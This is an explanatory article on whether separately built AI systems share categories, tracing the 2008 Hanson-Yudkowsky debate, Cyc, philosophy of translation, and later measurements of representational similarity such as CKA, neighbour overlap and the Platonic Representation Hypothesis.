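# Whether AI systems form categories that other systems cannot share

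## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson claim in 2008 about AIs sharing what they learn?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from data has to treat some inputs as alike and others as different, and the set of categories it uses is its ontology. Two systems that different people build separately might arrive at different categories, and one might then be unable to use what the other has learned. Researchers have asked how far AI systems agree with each other, whether one system can use what another has learned, and whether their categories resemble human ones. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, because two systems might agree perfectly and still use categories that no person would recognise.

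Much of the discussion goes back to a debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson is an economist who spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA (George Mason University, *Robin D. Hanson*). Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. They argued on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog where the two of them wrote most of the posts (Alignment Forum, *Overcoming Bias*). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of a live debate from June 2011 and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

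### Why sharing mattered

According to Sotala, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed, among other things, that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky called such a jump "foom", in which an AI improves its own design, uses the better design to find further improvements, and within weeks or even hours is far ahead of everything else on Earth.

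Trade in learned content makes that outcome less likely. If AIs can buy, sell or copy what they learn, an advance in one system soon spreads to the others, and growth is shared across an economy of systems and their owners. If they can't, each AI has only its own discoveries to build on, and one that learns slightly faster than the rest can pull ahead of them all.

Hanson approached the question as an economist. In his 16 November 2008 post "Friendliness Factors", he listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. Information leaks narrow the gap, and shared standards narrow it too, because competitors who build things in similar ways can understand and use what leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that the more competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary, and that this may work against shared standards.

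### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the case at length on 3 December 2008, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He began by describing the future he thought Hanson expected, warning that he might have it wrong. In that future, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and even skills, and improve together. Each is competent in its own field, and none is better than a human at everything. Yudkowsky thought this trading was much harder than it sounded.

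Yudkowsky used the term "cognitive content" for what AIs would trade, meaning what a system has learned, in the internal form it uses, as distinct from raw data. A programmer writing a chess program in 2008 could get databases of stored games, but there was no standard database of what earlier programs had worked out about chess, ready to plug into a new one. The same was true across the field. Yudkowsky attributed this mainly to the variety of architectures, or basic designs. He found it very hard to imagine any two of the designs proposed at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle the full range of human tasks) exchanging cognitive content directly. He thought that even setting up a language for them to exchange plain facts would take an immense amount of work.

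He then considered many AIs built by the same programmers on one architecture. He said these might be able to share learned content "with a fair amount of work", but that even this is less trivial than it seems. If two of them see an apple for the first time, independently form concepts of it, and build further content around those concepts, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language".

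Yudkowsky did not explain why. The reasoning seems to be that the shared source code doesn't determine which internal symbol or pattern will stand for apples. Each AI develops its own as it learns. It then uses that symbol or pattern to store later facts, such as that apples are edible or grow on trees, so the mismatch between AIs extends to everything built on the first concept.

As a result, AI programmers would find it so troublesome to import another system's content that they would start from standard examples and have the new program redo the learning. Yudkowsky extended the point from knowledge to self-improvement. He argued that an AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on different code. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them, and so would the further improvements they made possible.

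The argument contains five claims that evidence can bear on:

- (a) Two AIs that form a concept separately hold it in different internal forms.
- (b) This happens even when they run identical source code.
- (c) Differences of design make exchange harder still.
- (d) As AIs become more sophisticated, sharing gets harder before it gets easier.
- (e) People who build a new AI import data and have the system learn from it afresh, rather than importing what another system has learned.

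Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Claims (a) and (b) are only about internal form, so they could be true even if translation were easy. French and German atlases use different names for many countries but show the same countries. Claim (e) could be true for reasons unrelated to incompatible concepts. Yudkowsky remarked that the cheaper computing power becomes, the easier it is to share the data and do the learning on your own. A developer may train a new system from scratch simply because it is convenient.

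His support for these claims was also uneven. For (c) and (e), he could point to the field as it stood in 2008. Claims (a) and (b) rest on the apple story, which is a thought experiment. For (d), his impression was that AI would have to get very sophisticated before it was over the "hump", and he was not sure AIs would reach that level before a takeoff began. He wrote that anyone who expected sharing to become common in future would have to make the case for it.

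### What he conceded

Yudkowsky qualified these claims by noting that if both AIs look at a single apple at the same time, they can identify a concept they both have in mind, and can build up a common language from such shared moments. He still thought exchange would be difficult without a special language designed for sharing knowledge, but he had described a way to make one by showing both systems the same things and pairing up their internal representations.

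He allowed an exception for AIs that people deliberately design to trade with others in their "code-clade", his term for a family of programs with common code. He also thought some abstract insights would be easier to share than most content, and that a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform might be well worth selling. In the long run, he thought the difficulty of translation was less likely to stop superintelligences, minds far beyond the human level, from sharing what they learn.

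He wrote "difficult", which is a much weaker claim than saying that AIs form categories others cannot share. In the apple passage, he even assumes that the two AIs have a concept in common, since otherwise they would have nothing to identify by looking at the apple together. They differ in how each one writes the concept down. He does not discuss there whether two AIs might categorize the world so differently that one has no counterpart for the other's concept.

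He also considered the possibility that he was wrong about trade, and that a community of diverse AIs would exchange content, code and insights from the start. He argued that humans would still be in trouble, like a country in which no one can invest, because nobody can install such improvements in a biological brain.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes were among his examples of abandoned branches. As people learn what works, the advantages of scale and of using what others use lock in the popular approaches, and competitors turn to small variations on them. Those who keep to odd standards end up on the margins. Hanson thought the variety Yudkowsky had seen at conferences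 was to be expected from "visionaries", whereas developers of commercial software try much harder to match standards and share sources.

Hanson's reply also included an argument that does not depend on standards. He held that a mind, like a cell or a developed economy, needs a great deal of content as well as a good architecture. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups whose common standards let them accumulate improvements.

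Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that a human baby might be an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson agreed that babies get raw data, but said they also inherit, through their genes, a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with substantially less built in at the start. Hanson thought such an AI would not get very far without a way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

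Hanson quoted the apple passage but did not answer it. Standards are relevant to (c), because fewer designs mean fewer mismatches between them, and to (e), because they give builders something worth importing. But they don't settle whether two copies of the same standard program would each form a private code for apples.

The one fact available to both men was that AI systems shared little cognitive content in 2008, and both could explain it. Deep barriers to sharing would produce this result, but so would a young field that had not yet settled on its designs. A day after his main post, Yudkowsky made the general point that past data often fit more than one explanation, in criticizing Hanson's use of economic history. Someone would have to look again after designs had converged to tell which explanation was right.

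Yudkowsky and Hanson had barely changed their positions by their live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes internally but otherwise develop separately. Hanson compared AI development to the car industry. The first inventors built cars without matching them to roads or filling stations, but once an industry existed, its suppliers, repair shops and manufacturers had to fit together. He argued that the parts of an economy of smart machines would face the same pressure.

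By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. In a technical report included in the book, he described an extreme local scenario, in which it is easier for an AI to download a large dataset and relearn its lessons than to trade content, and an extreme global one, in which AIs are similar enough to trade freely. He still leaned towards the local scenario, mostly because he expected very large returns when an AI reinvests its intelligence in itself, and "to a lesser degree" because AI designs were diverse and incompatible. Easy sharing would therefore remove only the lesser of his two reasons for expecting a local takeoff. He respected Hanson's argument that the diversity and incompatibility might change. That argument, along with the faster progress of open-source chess programs that shared their algorithms, had shifted him significantly towards thinking the global scenario "not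 completely unthinkable".

### Cyc

Hanson had in mind the content of Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify itself and that both debaters admired. Eurisko eventually stopped growing, and Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He planned to have people write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in a logical notation, until a system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the result in 1993 as "a shared information resource, which many programs can usefully draw upon". Cyc was an attempt to supply what Yudkowsky said the field lacked.

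In "I Heart Cyc" (1 December 2008), Hanson called Lenat's view reasonable and praised the size, scope and integration of Cyc's knowledge base. He wrote that if knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, we should expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would play as before, since its skill never depended on the names of the pieces. A Cyc-style entry recording that Paris is the capital of France would become something like "G17 G4 G92". A human reader had been supplying the meaning from the English words. Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because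 replacing every word a person hears with a random one would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc. The AI systems that later succeeded did not import its knowledge, and they outperform it at almost everything. In July 2011 he had already allowed that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". Cyc's failure does not refute his broader view that an AI must inherit a great deal from human culture. Today's language models trained on an enormous amount of text that people had written for each other. People still disagree about who won the debate overall.

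### How today's systems work

Researchers can now test the five claims on neural networks, an approach that Yudkowsky rejected at the time. In a post of 7 December 2008, he recounted being asked whether he was using them and answering, "I think emphatically not." He objected that people who build an AI without understanding how it works have no grounds for predicting that it will turn out well.

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps. A list of numbers is called a vector. A photograph of an apple, for instance, goes in as a vector of brightness values, one or more for each dot of the picture. The steps come in layers, and in the simplest kind of network each layer takes the vector *x* that the layer before it produced and computes

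*f*(*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of numbers, each of which sets how strongly one entry of the incoming vector counts towards one entry of the outgoing vector. The list *b* holds constants to add, and *f* is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If *x* is (2, 1), the rows of *W* are (1, −1) and (−1, 0.5), and *b* is zero, then the sums are 1 and −1.5. This *f* replaces the −1.5 with zero, so the layer outputs (1, 0). The numbers in *W* and *b* are the network's weights, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them.

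The network's weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them without a programmer choosing the values. The program feeds the network examples from a large collection, the corpus, and measures how far each output is from the right one. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network does its task well. What it has learned about apples, or anything else, is stored in the weights, and very little of it is in the source code.

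A language model is a neural network trained largely on text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. After "the apple fell from the", it should give a high probability to "tree". To do this well across billions of pages, a network must learn a great deal about grammar and the world. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are language models of this kind, and most leading ones use variants of a single architecture, the transformer.

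Each layer between a network's input and output produces a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that point. Inputs that the network treats as similar tend to get vectors that are close together. Representations and weights are the closest these systems have to what Yudkowsky called cognitive content, and researchers who have a copy of a network can read every number in both.

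They can also reproduce the apple story almost exactly as he told it. They run one training program twice on the same corpus, changing only the random starting weights, and the two networks end up with different weights. Given the same photograph of an apple, one network may produce an internal vector that begins 0.9, 0, 2.1 and the other a vector that begins 0, 1.4, 0.3. The third number in one vector may be unrelated to the third number in the other. Both networks may still label the picture "apple".

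## What would it mean for two networks to share a category?

Suppose that two networks, A and B, represent pictures with vectors of only two numbers, and that a researcher records the vectors for three pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| pear | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A common way to compare two vectors is to multiply their matching entries and add the results. For vectors of length 1, such as these, the total is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two apple vectors give 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the two pear vectors and the two car vectors also give 0. By this measure, no item's vector in A is similar to its vector in B. A's vector for the car is identical to B's vector for the apple.

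Inside each network, however, the same sum gives 0.8 for apple and pear, 0.6 for pear and car, and 0 for apple and car. B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees, which changes the numbers but not the relations among the items. Since the direction of the vectors may be an accident of the random starting weights, comparing the raw numbers can't show whether A and B group things alike.

The researcher can find the turn with anchors, which are inputs shown to both networks. If the anchors are the apple and the car, the map must send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The only linear map (a fixed matrix that converts one network's vectors into the other's) that does both sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). It sends A's pear, (0.8, 0.6), to (−0.6, 0.8), which is B's pear, although the researcher never paired the pears. This is a small version of the shared-apple method that Yudkowsky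 conceded in 2008. Networks with longer vectors need more anchors, generally at least as many as each vector has numbers.

In this example the researcher could match the items without anchors. The pear's similarities to the other two items are 0.8 and 0.6, the apple's are 0.8 and 0, and the car's are 0.6 and 0. Each pair of values is different, so it identifies the item in B even without labels. If the pear were equally similar to the apple and the car, those two would have the same pair of values, and nothing inside the two networks would show which was which.

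### Six senses of "shared"

"Sharing a category" can mean several things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The same information: a researcher can work out from either network's vectors whether a picture shows an apple, usually by training a small program to read them.
2. The same neighbours: the items closest to the apple in A are also the closest to it in B.
3. The same geometry up to a linear map: one matrix turns A's vectors into B's, including vectors for items that nobody used to find the matrix.
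4. The same features: each network has a unit or a direction of its own that responds to apples.
5. The same causal role: later layers use the apple representation in the same way, so that altering it has the same effect on what each network does.
6. Interchangeable without translation: A's vector works when someone copies it straight into B.

Having the same information is a very weak standard for sharing a category. The brightness values of a photograph already contain the information that it shows an apple, but no one would say that the photograph has the category. The strictest standard is that representations are interchangeable without translation, and this is all Yudkowsky denies when he claims that two AIs hold a concept in different internal forms. Networks A and B fit his claim even though their geometry is identical. To show that one system has a category another cannot share,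 someone would have to show that the two fail a much less demanding standard.

The order is only rough, because a linear map can stretch as well as turn. If a network C had A's vectors with every second number tripled, its pear would be (0.8, 1.8) and its car (0, 3). The pear would now be closer to the car than to the apple, so its nearest neighbour would differ between A and C even though a simple matrix converts one into the other. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) draw a related distinction in neuroscience. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* treats the geometry of a brain region's responses as a summary that leaves out the roles of individual neurons, and topology (roughly, what lies near what) as a further abstraction.

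Matching geometry also doesn't show that two representations play the same causal role. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that studies comparing primate vision with neural networks may have produced contradictory findings because researchers drew wrong conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores. To find out what a representation does, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect.

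### Quine and Davidson on translation

Philosophers argued about how to match two systems of concepts before anyone could look inside one. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second translator could write "undetached rabbit part" instead and never meet a counterexample, since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees part of one.

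Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is right, so more evidence could not settle the question. His thesis allows many complete translation manuals that each fit all the evidence. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that a translator still can't switch between manuals at will.

The halfway pear is a small example of this. One translation manual pairs apple with apple and car with car, and another swaps them. Both preserve all the similarities, but a translator who took "apple" from one manual and "car" from the other would map both words to the same vector.

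An anchor would settle which of these two manuals to use, but it would not settle Quine's own case. Showing two networks an apple also shows them an apple's skin and something round. More anchors can separate two categories only if one sometimes appears without the other, as round things do without apples. A researcher can read a network's internal numbers, whereas Quine's translator had only the speaker's behaviour. Quine might not have counted this as an advantage, because he thought linguistic meaning contained nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals.

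Quine's student Donald Davidson questioned whether there could be concepts that others cannot share. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) discusses the popular idea that people or cultures organise experience through different systems of categories, with no translation between them. Davidson noted that different points of view make sense only if there is "a common coordinate system on which to plot them", and that if there is one, the views are not so incomparable. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, thought that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

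Davidson distinguished total from partial failure of translation, and argued that the idea of total failure makes no sense. He thought that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't language, but that this claim needed support, which he looked for in the link between language and belief. We can hardly credit a speaker with complex beliefs unless we can translate the speaker's words. He also considered a chain of languages in which Plutonian translates into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, but Plutonian does not translate into English. We would then have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

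This argument applies only partly to neural networks. Describing B as A turned by 90 degrees does put both in one coordinate system, as Davidson would expect. But his case depends on the idea that we recognise thought by interpreting speech, and a researcher can measure how well a network plays chess or predicts the weather without interpreting anything inside it. If a network did such a task very well and every attempt to map its representations onto another network's failed, that would be evidence of unshared categories. Davidson's argument gives a better reason to think that such a category would be hard to describe once found.

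### Networks with no common dimensions

The dispute closest to this question was over the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal that a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's possible activations. On this view, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are. If one network has three units in a layer and another has ten, they have no common dimensions. They argued that asking whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the original problem of when two concepts mean the same thing.

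Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions needn't match. They proposed measuring the distance between every pair of items in each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. With *m* items, each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. Turning, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling a network's vectors doesn't change the correlation. In the fruit example, the distances in both networks are 0.63 for apple and pear, 0.89 for pear and car, and 1.41 for apple and car, so the correlation is 1.

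Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They likened each way of encoding the light measurements to the sense organs of a different "species". Three of the encodings used the measured intensities in different formats. A fourth numbered the samples from 001 to 627 in order of colour, which preserved information about the categories but almost none of the distances between samples in the other encodings. They compared the networks at the middle layer, which had three units in each network.

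Networks that used the same encoding but started from different random weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations across the three intensity-based encodings were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten middle units had an average correlation of about 0.93 with each other, but their correlation with the input was only 0.23 for one encoding and 0.33 for the other. The correlation fell to about 0.3 between networks trained on intensities and networks trained on the numbered samples. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained the networks less in that experiment.

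Laakso and Cottrell answered the narrow objection by comparing networks with different numbers of units and getting meaningful scores. Their results are weaker evidence on whether networks arrive at the same categories by themselves, because the experimenters supplied the categories by training every network on the same five colour labels. The three intensity-based encodings were also fairly similar from the start, with correlations between about 0.6 and nearly 1.

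Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had answered a different question. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, but they had asked about the properties a thinker uses to tell things apart. A method for comparing brains of different sizes therefore does not show how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts. Suppose one person classifies rocks only by hardness, colour and weight, while another also judges how alive things are and considers rocks livelier than turtles. The two people agree on every dimension they share, but Fodor and Lepore doubted that their concepts of a rock are similar.

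They made the related point that the effect of a pattern of activity depends on what the neurons are connected to. A pattern across certain neurons might make an animal flee, but the same pattern might not have that effect if those neurons were part of a larger brain with other connections. They also doubted that similarity can substitute for sameness. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone there.

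In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland replied that the distances describe an abstract, functional structure that quite different brains or machines can share. He took a concept's content to be the way it portrays some part of the world, which depends on its relations to a person's other concepts. Fodor and Lepore took the content to be whatever the concept refers to in the world. Their disagreement with Churchland about networks was therefore largely about meaning, and measuring distances would not have settled it.

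### Matching concepts without labels

Churchland also took up an objection from the philosopher Evan Tiffany. Laakso and Cottrell had matched points in one network to points in another by the colour that produced each. Tiffany thought this looked like cheating in a theory that was supposed to find meaning in internal relations alone.

Churchland argued that the labels were unnecessary. He imagined two networks that each recognise members of four families, with one typical point for each family. The four points are the corners of a solid. If the two networks' solids have the same irregular shape, a researcher can line up their longest edges and rotate one solid until all the corners meet, trying its mirror image as well. The corners that meet are the matching concepts. If the shape is symmetric, the solids fit together perfectly in more than one way, so the translation is indeterminate. Churchland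 considered this possible but extremely unlikely in a network of any size.

Real networks would not match perfectly, so he scored how close they come. For each pair of matching edges, with lengths *d* and *d*′, the score uses the difference relative to the total:

similarity = 1 − average of |*d* − *d*′| / (*d* + *d*′)

Networks A and B score 1. Moving B's pear to the halfway position would lower the score to about 0.94. Churchland suggested that if no mapping scored above about 0.5, the two systems would be close to what philosophers call incommensurable. So he allowed for categories that two systems cannot share, and gave a rough way to detect them.

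Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky had already written a program that does the matching. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, gave it nothing but two tables of distances, one for each system of concepts. It works as follows:

- The program creates a score for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. All the scores start near 0.5.
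- A pairing gains support if the two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts that are themselves becoming paired. Two distances *d* and *d*′ count as similar to the degree *e*^(−|*d* − *d*′|).
- A pairing loses support if either of its concepts is also becoming paired with something else.
- The program updates all the scores together, thousands of times, and accepts the pairings that end above 0.55.

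If all the scores in the fruit example start at 0.5, the correct pairings receive support of 0.73 for the apples, 0.88 for the pears and 0.80 for the cars in the first round. Every wrong pairing receives 0.71. These leads are small, but when a pairing's score rises, it raises the scores of pairings consistent with it and lowers those of its rivals.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program by scattering points at random to represent concepts, copying them, and moving each copy slightly. Larger systems were easier to match. With a displacement of 0.3%, the program matched all the concepts correctly less than half the time for systems of three, 74% of the time for systems of five, and 92% of the time for systems of fifteen. A larger system allows more wrong pairings, but each concept also has more relations that distinguish it from the others. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave the program one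 correct pairing as a hint, it matched many of the other concepts more reliably. The program could also leave concepts unmatched when they had no counterpart. In one test, each system had three concepts that fitted the other system and one that did not, and the program paired only the three.

The displacements were tiny, however, and performance fell quickly as they grew. At 0.6%, the program matched all fifteen concepts only 17% of the time. That is far better than chance, but two systems that learned separately could easily differ by more. The experiment also assumed that a correct translation existed, because one system was a copy of the other. It shows that internal relations can be enough to find a translation, but not whether separately trained networks are similar enough for this to work. Later researchers tested that by translating between text models without a dictionary.

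Goldstone and Rogosky thought their results gave some support to an argument that Lenat, the founder of Cyc, and Edward Feigenbaum made in 1991. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that if someone replaced every name in a very large knowledge base with a label such as G001 or G002, people could use their knowledge of the world to work out the original names. Yudkowsky later used a similar test against Cyc, but by Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument a large enough system would pass. However, the people working out the names already have concepts that mean something to them. Goldstone and Rogosky cautioned that finding which concepts correspond does not tell anyone what the concepts mean.

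When Yudkowsky published the apple story, Laakso and Cottrell's method was ten years old and Goldstone and Rogosky's was six. Neuroscientists had faced the same difficulty in comparing computer models with brains, because nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which channel of a brain recording. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced what became a standard way around this problem, and it appeared nine days before his post.

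### What a shared representation is about

Even a perfect match between two networks may leave it unclear what their representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, made this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that increasingly capable networks converge on one shared representation of reality. They drew on what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog or a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the system is mistaken when it sees the horse. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or badly lit horse", and the system has made no mistake.

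Comparing two networks doesn't remove this difficulty. If both respond to badly lit horses as they do to dogs, their geometries can match perfectly whether the shared category means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Landau and Keren concluded that similar structure shows that networks organise information in similar ways, but that a further argument is needed to show they represent the same reality.

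The best reply is that what a system does with a state helps determine what the state means. Landau and Keren themselves took this idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that internal states can acquire content through learning and feedback, without a history of biological evolution. If a network learned to label dogs, and its later layers use the state to produce the label "dog", then a horse that triggers the state causes an error by the standard used in training. To support such a claim, researchers would have to trace the state's causal role in later parts of the network. This reply helps less when two categories apply to all the same training examples, because the network would succeed equally often whichever category its state stood for.

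Landau and Keren also described a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data, and which leaves open what reality is like. That convergence would be enough for the trade Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Two AIs that both mistake badly lit horses for dogs could easily exchange what they know about "dogs", but a person who relied on either would sometimes be told that a horse was a dog.

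## Do separately trained networks group things the same way?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks that different groups had trained on different data. They hold that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and that larger networks trained on more varied tasks are further along. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both reflect the same thing, so networks trained only on pictures and networks trained only on text may come to represent it alike.

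Huh and colleagues, like Laakso and Cottrell in 1998, compare the similarities within one network to the similarities within another. In an example on their project page, a text network and an image network are aligned if the words "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in the text network as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the image network.

### Two ways to score agreement

Most of the evidence depends on two scores, and they can give different answers about the same networks.

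Neighbour overlap, or mKNN, looks only at which items are close to each other. For each of *n* items, a researcher finds the *k* items whose vectors lie nearest to it in network A, and does the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mKNN = (1/*n*) × Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*_A(*i*) is the set of item *i*'s nearest neighbours in A, the bars denote the number of items in both sets, and the sum runs over all items. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both networks.

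In the fruit example, network C was a stretched copy of A in which only the pear's nearest neighbour had changed. With *k* = 1, two of the three items have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap between A and C is 0.67.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities among all the items, including those that are far apart. The researcher subtracts each network's average vector from its other vectors, then multiplies and adds the entries of every pair of vectors, as in the fruit example. This gives one table of similarities for each network, *K* and *L*, and the score measures how nearly proportional the tables are:

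CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's vectors does not change the CKA score, so A and B score 1. A and C score 0.97, so the stretching that gave one item in three a different neighbour barely lowers CKA.

### What Huh and colleagues measured

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and *k* = 10. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks. The models that did well on the most tasks overlapped most with each other, while the weak models varied more. The sample was less diverse than its size suggests, since 49 of the 78 were small networks with the same design and training objective. Those 49 were trained on different pictures, some of them synthetic, so some weak models may have been unusual because of their training data.

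Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. They gave each picture to the vision models and its caption to the language models, then measured the overlap with *k* = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model whose training included captions, overlapped with the language models more than the other vision models did.

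The overlap reached only 0.16, however, so a typical item shared fewer than two of its ten neighbours. Random neighbours would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference still to explain. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that part of the gap comes from information in the picture that the caption leaves out.

The researchers first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend". They switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Neighbour overlap is a reasonable way to test whether networks form the same categories, but it gives less support to the claim that they share one representation.

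### How chance raises the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. For unrelated networks, the expected neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 10/1,023 in the Wikipedia comparison whatever the width. The expected CKA is of order *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width, so it rises as networks get wider. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of pairing the items:

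√(*P*_A × *P*_B) / (*n* − 1)

*P* is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a network's vectors effectively spread over. If both networks produced pure noise, with 1,024 numbers per vector and 1,024 items, the average would be about 0.5. Real networks' vectors spread over fewer dimensions than noise, but the count of numbers per vector in this comparison ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number.

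Some similarity scores are uninformative when vectors are this wide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues about scores that count two networks as the same whenever an invertible linear map joins them. Once the width reaches the number of items, such a score is generally the same for every pair of networks, because some matrix will turn any set of vectors into any other. This is why it mattered that the map in the fruit example also worked for the pear, which the researcher had not used to find the map.

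The other cause is depth. Comparing each layer of a 12-layer network with each layer of a 32-layer one gives 384 scores, and the highest of 384 scores that arise by chance is well above a typical one. Bigger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling, a procedure they call null calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the true pairing of pictures and captions, and keep the best one, *s*.
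2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, compute all the scores again, and keep the best.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the best scores exceed.
5. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that shuffled data could easily produce becomes 0. Every shuffle repeats the search for the best layers, so the threshold includes any increase in the score that comes from the search itself.

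The fruit example shows why this is necessary. There are only six ways to pair A's three items with C's. The true pairing has a CKA of 0.97 and the average over all six is 0.54, but a wrong pairing that matches A's apple with C's car has an even higher CKA of 0.997. A CKA of 0.97 on three items is therefore no evidence that two networks agree.

### What is left after the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score correlated with the language models' ability to predict text. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well two sets of vectors fit together after the best rotation. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

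The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is the claim that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and follows from it, since networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the correction weakens the evidence for global convergence but does not rule it out.

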